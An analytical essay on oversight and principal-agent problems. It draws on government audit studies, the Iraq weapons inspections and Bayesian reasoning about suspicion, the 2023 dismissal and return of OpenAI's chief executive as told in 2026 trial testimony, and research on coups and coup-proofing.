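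The experiment doesn't show that officials can do without supervision. The researchers could see what the officers paid and compare it with the price of similar goods. An overseer that stops approving decisions in advance needs a similar way to judge the results.

### Brazil: audits reduced later corruption

Brazil's audits are probably the best evidence that ordinary government audits can improve conduct for years. Starting in 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money, and some were chosen more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared previously audited municipalities with ones being audited for the first time.

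Corruption was about 8 percent lower in previously audited municipalities, and the chance of later legal action was about 20 percent higher. A lottery had chosen which municipalities to audit, so it is unlikely that the auditors had gone to more honest ones first. Avis and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to officials' greater fear of prosecution and other non-electoral consequences.

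However, they measured later corruption with the same kind of audit. Auditors who look only at federal money would miss theft that had moved to local funds, and officials who had been audited once might have become better at hiding corruption. The true reduction could therefore be smaller than 8 percent. But the rise in legal action shows that the audits had consequences for officials.

### Which designs avoid the damage?

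These checks took place in different countries and covered very different kinds of work, so comparing them can only suggest why some did better than others. Still, several differences seem too closely connected to the results to be accidental.

A check does less harm when it covers the result the overseer wants. Indonesian auditors inspected the road as well as the receipts, so officials couldn't satisfy them with paperwork alone. Ecuador wanted to tax profit but could verify mainly revenue, which left firms free to adjust their reported costs. An overseer that can't check everything can sometimes reduce what the agent is free to adjust. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a government might allow firms to deduct only costs that are easy to verify.

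The overseer also has to compare how much scrutiny each of the agent's options attracts. Chile's auditors could have checked a random selection of the steps in an auction and used the time saved to check whether each "emergency" was real. They could also have examined more direct contracts. But auditors who check fewer steps will miss some genuine mistakes, and an agency that judges its auditors by how many infractions they find will be reluctant to change.

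Somebody who wants the check to succeed needs to control the penalties. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly undermine them. That goes too far as a general rule, because some nurses really were out giving vaccinations, and a scheme with no exemptions would have punished them for doing their jobs. It would be better to have somebody outside the health administration verify a random sample of the exemptions.

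The Indonesian audits also worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that audits would cut missing spending in those villages to about 6 percent. Auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger, and seldom proved theft. Village heads who would soon face voters had more reason to fear a public reading of even these findings.

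Inspecting the agent's work afterwards avoids the delays that Pakistani officers suffered, because the agent doesn't have to wait for permission. But it is a poor substitute for approval when a single decision could do irreversible damage.

An overseer also needs a way to notice when a check is doing harm. The shift away from auctions surprised the Comptroller's leaders, whose routine records listed infractions but not how auditors had treated different kinds of purchase. Olken learned about the relatives' jobs from a household survey, and Banerjee and colleagues learned about the nurses from unannounced visits. Before tightening a check, an overseer can pick a few important outcomes that the check doesn't cover and measure them independently, without attaching rewards to them. If the checked figures improve while these outcomes get worse, the agent has probably moved its effort or its misconduct.

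## Can too much suspicion mislead an overseer?

An overseer has good reason to trust an agent less after the agent has fooled it. But suspicion can grow until no evidence would reduce it, and the overseer then sees deception where there is none. Overseers made both mistakes in Iraq. International inspectors missed a large secret nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

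### The programme that inspectors missed

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. They mainly checked that the declared material was still there, while Iraq did its weapons work in places they didn't visit. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, later cited these inspections as a warning that imperfect checks can create a false sense of security.

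Intelligence agencies did little better. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), part of a report by a US presidential commission, describes an American assessment from November 1990. Analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, so they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They took reassurance from the lack of evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. After the Gulf War of early 1991, they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

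### What worked after 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the rest. Inspectors from both could visit undeclared sites without notice.

Iraq at first tried to hide its nuclear programme. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, had staff collect the incriminating documents and equipment and keep moving them. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to large enrichment programmes after the IAEA confronted it with evidence, but it still hid much of its work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium. That September, inspectors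 seized nuclear documents in a surprise search in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

Iraq did not control its foreign suppliers' sales records. From them, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, though it denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel fled to Jordan the next month, Iraq admitted much more, and inspectors obtained many documents and some equipment.

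The inspectors also set up long-term monitoring of factories that could serve both civilian and military purposes, and controls on Iraq's imports. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the other parts of its final report that this monitoring had made it complicated and risky to use such factories secretly.

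Suspicion was the right attitude for most of this period. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that it passed off as civilian. UN inspectors didn't supervise the plant's destruction until 1996. An overseer that relaxed in 1994 because Iraq seemed to be cooperating would have repeated the mistake of the 1980s.

### Weapons destroyed in secret

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

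The Security Council had required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision. Iraq destroyed them in secret instead, which removed both the evidence that it had broken the rules and the evidence it would later need to show that it had stopped. Its leaders had ordered staff to erase every trace of the biological programme. PBS (2004) reported that the regime also avoided keeping written records.

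Iraq eventually declared that it had filled 157 bombs with biological agents. In early 2003, inspectors with Iraq's cooperation could account for 128 of them. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could search anywhere and question captured officials, but it still could not rule out that the remains of up to 25 bombs were missing. It also never got a clear account of what had happened to the agent Iraq had stored in bulk. So even a completely honest Iraqi government could not have proved its case in 2002.

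Iraqi officials also knowingly gave the UN false information about biological weapons right up to the war. Some of the obstruction may not have been government policy. The Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Cheater's Dilemma* notes that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully. He had a principal-agent problem of his own, and outsiders could easily misread his intentions from his subordinates' behaviour.

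### How much should a clean inspection reassure?

An invented example shows how much an overseer should learn when inspectors find nothing. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a country is hiding weapons. If the weapons exist, a search has a chance $d$ of finding them. If they don't exist, the search finds nothing. After a clean search, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that the country is hiding weapons at

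$$\frac{0.8\,(1-d)}{0.8\,(1-d) + 0.2}$$

| Chance that the search would find existing weapons | Suspicion after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

The visits to declared sites before 1991 belong near the top of this table, because they had almost no chance of revealing undeclared work.

A clean search makes it less likely that an agent is hiding anything, but some overseers conclude only that the agent must be very good at hiding things. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a government is hiding weapons. Half of the governments that hide weapons are clumsy, so a search always exposes them, and half are so skilful that it never does. A clean search rules out the clumsy ones. If this government is hiding weapons, it must be skilful, but the chance that it is hiding any has fallen to 67 percent. Further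 searches of the same kind won't change that figure.

In this example a clean search can never increase suspicion, because a country without weapons is at least as likely to produce one as a country with them. If $d$ is 50 percent, the overseer can work out before the search that inspectors have a 40 percent chance of finding weapons, which would raise suspicion to 100 percent. They have a 60 percent chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 67 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 80 percent, the same as before the search, so an overseer who expects to become more suspicious after either result has made a mistake.

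Missing records are different, because an innocent country might be expected to have kept records. Suppose that 90 percent of governments hiding weapons would have no records of destroying them, compared with 30 percent of governments that really had destroyed them. The lack of records would then raise suspicion from 80 to 92 percent. But a government that had destroyed its weapons in secret and avoided paperwork would probably have no records either. If 90 percent of such governments had none, suspicion should stay at 80 percent. To interpret the gaps in Iraq's records, analysts therefore had to consider what records an innocent Iraq would have, rather than an innocent country with better record-keeping, such as Sweden.

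### What the inspectors found in 2002 and 2003

The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, after it stopped cooperating. They returned in November 2002 as part of a new body, UNMOVIC, and in just under four months they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found more than 70 missiles of a type that broke the UN's range limit, but only a few old, empty chemical munitions. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

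The value of $d$ for this search is hard to know. In October 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, had warned that Iraq was hiding material in homes and schools and that inspectors without specific information wouldn't know where to look. If that was true, even hundreds of visits to factories would reveal little. But this reasoning also meant that no inspection result could clear Iraq.

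Visits based on tips were more informative, because tips gave inspectors specific places to look. Britain gave the inspectors intelligence about 19 sites, and they followed up a little over half of the leads. According to the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the British inquiry led by Lord Butler, the inspectors found missile engines at one site, nuclear documents from 1991 at another and conventional munitions at a third, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. One source's information matched the inspectors' discoveries reasonably well, while leads from the other sources appear to have produced nothing.

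A failed lead should lower suspicion because it makes the weapons less likely to exist and the source's other reports less likely to be reliable. The Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that neither intelligence officials nor policymakers formally re-evaluated the intelligence as the negative results accumulated. Both groups seem to have assumed that the intelligence was right, and that the inspectors found little because Iraq was deceptive and the inspectors were weak.

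### A theory that almost nothing could disprove

American analysts treated other evidence similarly. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, in both dimensions and material. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought rockets were the likelier use. The CIA suggested that the rockets were probably a cover story. The presidential commission wrote that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they counted even contradictory facts as support.

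The analysts had reason to be puzzled, because Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need. The Iraq Survey Group later traced this largely to office politics. The head of the weapons industry made unreasonable demands, and engineers who feared blame for inaccurate rockets tightened the specifications without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. An overseer who assumes that everything an agent does serves one clever plan will miss explanations like this.

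Analysts also gave too much weight to reports that fitted what they already believed. Almost all the American intelligence on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission noted that repeated items in the president's daily briefing could look like confirmation even when they came from one source.

The analysts were hard to reassure in 2002 because they remembered 1991 and worried about another surprise of that kind. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that in Britain, too, past underestimates had influenced later assessments more than past overestimates had. It accepted that some worst-case estimates were justified, because it would have been irresponsible to send troops into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no chemical weapons. But later assessments tended to repeat these estimates without making clear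 that they described the worst case. An army can issue gas masks without believing that a gas attack is likely, so the judgement that a precaution is needed should be recorded separately from the judgement of how likely the threat is.

The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a later and broader British investigation, found that neither the JIC nor policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. They dismissed Iraq's denials as more evidence of a strategy of denial. When Iraq published a detailed rebuttal of Britain's claims in October 2002, nobody considered the risk Iraq would have run by making specific statements that inspectors might soon disprove. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it wrote its final report, later called Iraq's decision to admit the inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. A bluffing government might also have issued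 denials and let inspectors in, so this was weak evidence that Iraq was telling the truth, but the JIC and policymakers should have given it some weight.

Iraq's weapons were harder to assess at the time than they seem in hindsight. The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, given its record, and noted that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt weapons work. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wrote afterwards that his gut feeling had been that Iraq was still hiding something. Analysts could hardly have been confident that Iraq had no weapons, but they could have told their governments how little they knew.

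The memory of 1991 can't explain everything, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that American assessments had been fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year, agencies still believed that most of Iraq's capacity was gone, and they had no direct evidence that chemical or biological weapons remained. It is also unclear whether better analysis would have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove a threat and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, a more careful reading of the inspections might have changed little.

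### What did Iraq stand to gain from honesty?

The overseers' attitude also affected how much Iraq could gain by telling the truth. Under the Security Council's resolution of April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The United States could veto any Council decision that Iraq had complied.

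Let $V$ be the value to an agent of escaping punishment, and $C$ the cost of disclosing everything, including embarrassment and lost military advantage. If the chance of escape is $q_1$ after full disclosure and $q_0$ otherwise, disclosure pays only if

$$(q_1 - q_0)\,V > C$$

Suppose relief from sanctions is worth 100 to the agent, and the agent loses 20 by disclosing. If disclosure raises the chance of relief from 10 to 60 percent, the expected gain is 50, which is more than the loss, so the agent discloses. If the overseer intends to keep the sanctions whatever happens, the chance is 10 percent either way, and the agent loses 20 by disclosing and gains nothing. Harsher sanctions would not help in this second case, because doubling the value of relief doubles the reward for honesty only when disclosure improves the chance of relief.

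Iraq may have faced a worse problem, because confessing could make relief less likely. After Kamel fled, Iraq admitted that it had hidden Scud-type missiles but said it had destroyed them in 1991. This appears to have been true, but the UN couldn't verify it and became more wary of Iraq's admissions. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that Iraqi leaders feared each new admission would provoke hostile governments and embarrass friendly ones, so they tried to admit only what they thought others already knew. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post that quotes a history of Iraq's weapons programmes, gives the example of a machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Declaring it would only have made them ask what else was missing.

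Braut-Hegghammer (2020) called the problem the "cheater's dilemma" because both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that the Security Council would lift the sanctions.

The UN had good reason to be wary, since each confession proved that Iraq had lied before. An overseer can't promise to find every confession reassuring, but it can reduce the penalty for past lies that the agent corrects by a certain date. It can also say in advance what evidence would settle each open question. Before making an answer a condition of relief, the overseer should know whether any evidence could settle the question.

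### Did only pressure produce disclosure?

Some evidence supports the harsher view that Iraq revealed things only when it had no choice. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that aggressive inspections forced Saddam to admit the nuclear programme. Iraq admitted making biological agents after UNSCOM traced its imports, and it let inspectors return in 2002 under the threat of invasion. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that Iraq often faced little punishment for obstruction. If it delayed inspectors for an hour or two while staff cleared a site, the worst it could expect was continued sanctions and very limited military strikes.

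Pressure on Iraq was probably necessary, but it seems to have worked partly because Iraq hoped for relief from sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq gave up its long-range missiles to end sanctions quickly. It also judged that Iraq abandoned its biological weapons programme in late 1995, when the economy was at its lowest point, because discovery would have hurt its chances of relief. By 1998 Saddam believed he had done what the UN required but no longer expected the Security Council to lift the sanctions. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors that year. These findings rely heavily on interviews with captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution and tried to shift blame.

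Sanctions relief had also become less valuable to Iraq. From late 1996 the UN let it sell oil to pay for food and other civilian goods, and by 2003 smuggling, kickbacks and unauthorised trade deals had brought in more than $11 billion. In December 1999 the Security Council offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors, but Iraq refused. The Council was trying to raise $q_1$ after $V$ had fallen. An overseer should therefore make a credible offer while the agent still badly needs what the overseer is offering.

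The United States had a serious reason not to make such an offer. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so rewarding him for disarming could have helped him rearm. The obvious answer was to relax trade restrictions in stages while keeping the inspectors, monitoring and controls on weapons-related imports. The UN's plan for Iraq included long-term monitoring, and MERIP's *A Case for Concern Not a Case for War* (2003) argued that inspections had already kept Iraq's capacity for aggression acceptably low.

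Before the inspectors returned, the Washington Institute warned that if they found nothing, it would be hard to sustain governments' political will for monitoring. That danger is real, and it's a reason to secure the money and legal authority for monitoring in advance, but it doesn't make finding nothing weaker evidence about whether the weapons exist.

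## What happens when the overseer tries to remove the agent?

An overseer who has lost confidence in an agent may prefer to replace it rather than keep checking it. Removal ends the problem if it works, but after a failed attempt the agent stays, knows who tried to remove it, and may influence who oversees it next. The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to rehire him four days later. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal then left the board.

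The public knows an unusual amount about this dispute because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and others for allegedly abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose. Most of the main participants in the dismissal testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Nearly all of them had something at stake. Altman was defending his reputation, the former directors were defending their decision, and two of the most important witnesses had since founded their own AI companies.

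### What directors say they had not been told

OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a profit-seeking subsidiary. The directors were supposed to serve the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity rather than serve investors. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not.

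Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch a year earlier from social media, the Daily Journal reported. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Toner concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced extreme concern about how the launch happened, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

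McCauley described concerns including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The board she had joined was designed to resist pressure from investors, but that design worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

Altman rejected these accounts. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, adding that he felt badly about the misunderstandings. Under cross-examination, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and described the episode as miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

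### How the evidence reached the board

Toner said the decision began when Sutskever confided his own worries about Altman. She said the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

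Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reported from the trial exhibits that she had complained to Altman himself in September 2022. She wrote that constant panic and changing priorities were creating chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She later passed screenshots and other information to Sutskever.

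In her most serious allegation, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever relied on Murati's account when he included this episode in his memo. He testified in October 2025 that he had not spoken to the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He also had not contacted several other people the memo named as witnesses, and did not recall discussing this with the other directors.

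Murati's account was direct evidence of what Altman had told her. But the directors also needed to know what the lawyer had told Altman, and one conversation with the lawyer might have settled that. Sutskever said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

### Why they gave no warning

Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but thought it was hopeless while most directors were clearly friendly to Altman. A series of departures then changed the board's majority.

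That majority might not have lasted. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising a competitor, Anthropic. He testified that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board, and that he had at one point supported the idea. The directors therefore had some reason to hurry, although Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience.

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. The next day OpenAI announced that a deliberative review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that nobody had told him beforehand. He couldn't get clear answers from the directors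 afterwards, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

### The board loses the company

The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he decided to leave with Altman. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

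Murati, the interim chief executive, did not defend the decision. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay in his job despite her complaints. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Toner's account was much harsher. She said Murati had told the board she would serve only if it could make the decision legitimate, but showed no interest in telling staff that her own conversations with directors had contributed to the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see how the wind was blowing, when in fact "she was the wind".

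By Sunday, 19 November, the directors were negotiating over Altman's return while also looking for a replacement. They issued another statement saying that his lack of transparency had undermined their supervision of the company, again without giving examples. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Altman had texted Murati to ask what would improve matters, and offered to walk away if that would help.

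Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and Nadella offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave. They complained that the way the board had dismissed Altman had jeopardised their work. Murati was the first signatory. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

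Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. By his account, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but thought the board's situation was nothing like that.

Altman testified that he would return only if a "stable" board that "would work with me" replaced the old one. On 21 November the board agreed to take him back. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat. According to OpenAI, the new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat and promised an independent review.

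### What the review and the trial settled

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had traced the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

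Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said WilmerHale had concluded that the directors acted in good faith and did not foresee some of the instability that followed. He also said their concerns had not been about product safety, the company's finances or statements to its customers, according to OODA Loop (2024). OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders can't compare its conclusions with the evidence. The trial exhibits included texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed candidates for the new board, which is a reason to be cautious about a review that board commissioned. However, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Larry Summers, the two directors who oversaw it.

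The trial did not resolve who was right about the dismissal. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk had asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, and that the court also dismissed his claim against Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports that one of Musk's lawyers responded with the word "Appeal", but that his legal team told the court it had not decided how to proceed.

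### Formal power against real authority

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, so the board's formal authority to remove Altman was not in doubt. But real authority, or effective control over the decision, lay largely with people who could leave, because the directors couldn't make engineers work for his successor.

An engineer's decision to stay depended heavily on what she expected her colleagues to do. Suppose a job at an intact OpenAI is worth 100 to her, and a job at one that has lost most of its staff is worth 20. If her best outside offer is worth 30, she will stay as long as the chance $x$ that the company remains intact satisfies

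$$100x + 20(1 - x) > 30$$

which means any chance above one in eight. If Microsoft then offers her a job alongside her old colleagues, worth 60, she will stay only if the chance is above one in two. These numbers are invented, but they show how an outside offer can empty a company even if most of its staff would rather stay. The board's silence and Murati's refusal to endorse its decision presumably lowered employees' estimates of $x$ at the same time. Many also held equity that would have lost value in a collapse.

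The directors had named a successor without making sure that she supported the dismissal. They also lacked allies. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and nobody had asked whether it would keep doing so under a new chief executive.

The directors could not easily show others their evidence. Screenshots of private messages would have pointed to Murati as a source, and she might have expected reprisals if Altman returned. A public accusation based partly on second-hand reports could have led to a lawsuit. An inquiry by outside lawyers would have given the directors findings they could describe without exposing their sources. It might also have cleared Altman of some of the allegations, which would have been just as useful to know.

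The difficulty is that looking for allies endangers secrecy. Suppose a dismissal has a 30 percent chance of lasting if the board consults nobody, and each key person it wins over beforehand adds 15 points. Each of them may also tip off the chief executive, and then the plan fails:

| Key people consulted | Chance of success if each has a 10% chance of talking | Chance of success if each has a 30% chance of talking |
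|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 32% |
| 2 | 49% | 29% |
| 4 | 59% | 22% |

Whether secrecy was sensible therefore depended on how discreet Nadella and the senior staff would have been, and the directors could only guess at that. If they would have been fairly discreet, secrecy did the directors more harm than good. A board can also wait to consult people until it has the votes and the papers ready, which leaves little time for a warning to do damage. Calling Nadella an hour before the announcement would have risked very little, though he might still have sided with Altman.

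### Could the directors have succeeded?

*OpenAI*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Sutskever's testimony, argues that Altman's dismissal would have worked if the directors had explained their reasons from the start and carried it out well. It also argues that Murati could have become the permanent chief executive, and that the dismissal failed because she didn't support the directors. Staff did object to the process, and Murati did want a better explanation. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, so it's doubtful that a fuller statement would have won her over.

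WilmerHale's findings suggest that the directors made a different mistake. If Altman's conduct did not require his removal, they might have done better to raise their concerns with him and hold a proper inquiry. That fits Altman's account of a misunderstanding. But doing so would have warned him, and Sutskever feared that Altman would use a warning to end the discussions. Nobody can now test whether that fear was justified.

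A more pessimistic answer is that by late 2023, OpenAI's employees and its largest investor may have depended so much on Altman that no amount of preparation would have made his dismissal last. The speed of the reversal is some evidence for this, although a badly explained dismissal might have collapsed just as quickly. If so, the directors' main mistake was earlier, when they let the company grow around one person without gaining more control over it.

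Partial steps would have made most sense at that earlier stage. After the ChatGPT launch, the board could have listed the decisions it had to hear about in advance and told the company's lawyers and its internal safety board to report to it directly, all without accusing anyone. The directors would have known more if Altman had complied, and would have had a simple, documented breach to show staff and investors if he had not. An open inquiry in autumn 2023 would have been riskier, because a chief executive who knows he might lose his job has time to gather support.

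Uber, the ride-hailing company, offers a rough comparison. In June 2017 its founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, took a leave of absence after an outside law firm had investigated the company's culture. A week later he resigned because five major investors demanded it, as Isaac (2017) reported in the *New York Times* article *Uber Founder Travis Kalanick Resigns as C.E.O.* Uber had no successor ready, and more than a thousand employees reportedly petitioned for his return, but the investors did not change their position. The investigation and leave of absence may have helped prepare people for his removal, though months of public scandal had already done much to prepare them. The main difference from OpenAI was that Uber's investors wanted the chief executive out.

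### Why a strong army is hard to control

Rulers have faced the same problem with their generals for much longer, and there are far more cases to study. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempted coups, about half of which succeeded. The comparison with companies concerns positions of power, not the character of the people who hold them.

A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can weaken the army to be safe from it, but then an invader or rebel movement may win. A company's board has a milder version of the problem, because the qualities that make an executive valuable also win the loyalty of staff and investors.

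McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the danger does not simply grow with the army's strength. Officers who overthrow the government inherit its enemies, so a serious outside threat can keep them loyal. Suppose power is worth 100 to a general, loyal service is worth 40, and a coup would succeed 60 percent of the time. In peacetime he expects 60 from a coup, so he tries one. Now suppose an invader threatens the country. A united army would hold the invader off 80 percent of the time, but an army that had just fought over the capital would do so only 40 percent of the time. Loyalty is now worth

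$$0.8 \times 40 = 32$$

and a coup is worth only

$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 24$$

so the general stays loyal. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, disloyalty comes from disagreement about the threat. A ruler who believes that an invasion is likely may build up the army and expect the danger to keep it loyal, while officers who know that the danger is small feel free to turn on him. This is a theoretical result, and it leaves out officers who rebel over ideology or insults. But it shows how better information about the outside world, and not just greater strength, can make an agent harder to control.

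### Rulers purge when it is safe

Sudduth (2017), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators tend to avoid purging the generals they have most reason to fear, because an officer who expects to lose his position, and perhaps his life, has a reason to strike first. They instead purge rivals when those rivals are temporarily least able to respond with a coup. One such period is soon after the dictator has seized power in a coup himself, when potential opponents haven't had time to organise.

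Suppose a ruler thinks a general has a 30 percent chance of eventually overthrowing him. If a purge would provoke a coup with a 50 percent chance of success, the ruler is safer leaving the general in place. If the general's allies are abroad or in disarray and the coup would have only a 10 percent chance, the ruler is safer purging him now. The general's weakness is temporary, and the ruler may not get another opportunity, though from outside the purge can look like cruelty towards a harmless man.

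Sudduth's evidence supports this account of timing, but it can't show that purges are safe in general. If rulers mostly purge when the risk is low, many purges will succeed for that reason alone, and a ruler who purged while facing a strong rival might fall. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader Survival and Purges after a Failed Coup d'État*, found that leaders who purged their rivals after surviving a coup attempt lasted longer in office. But a leader strong enough to purge widely would probably have lasted longer anyway.

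### Building a counterweight

A ruler who can't safely remove the generals can create a separate force to balance them, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, studied these counterweights using data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years and case studies of coup attempts. Coups were less likely to succeed where a counterweight existed, because plotters had to deal with armed men outside the army's chain of command. But creating a new counterweight was associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt in the following year. Regular officers resent a rival for money and status, and they may attempt a coup before it grows.

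Those findings are compatible, because one concerns the outcome of an attempt and the other how often officers try. The evidence on attempts is harder to interpret, because a ruler who already senses a plot has more reason to create a guard, and some of the attempts might have happened without it. Case histories suggest that resentment of the guard plays a part. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment separate from the regular army. Officers overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad, and one of their leaders later wrote of the army's anger at the guard's better treatment. The guard fought back at the president's residence but surrendered within a day. In Kenya, by contrast, a paramilitary police unit helped loyal soldiers defeat a coup by members of the air force in August 1982.

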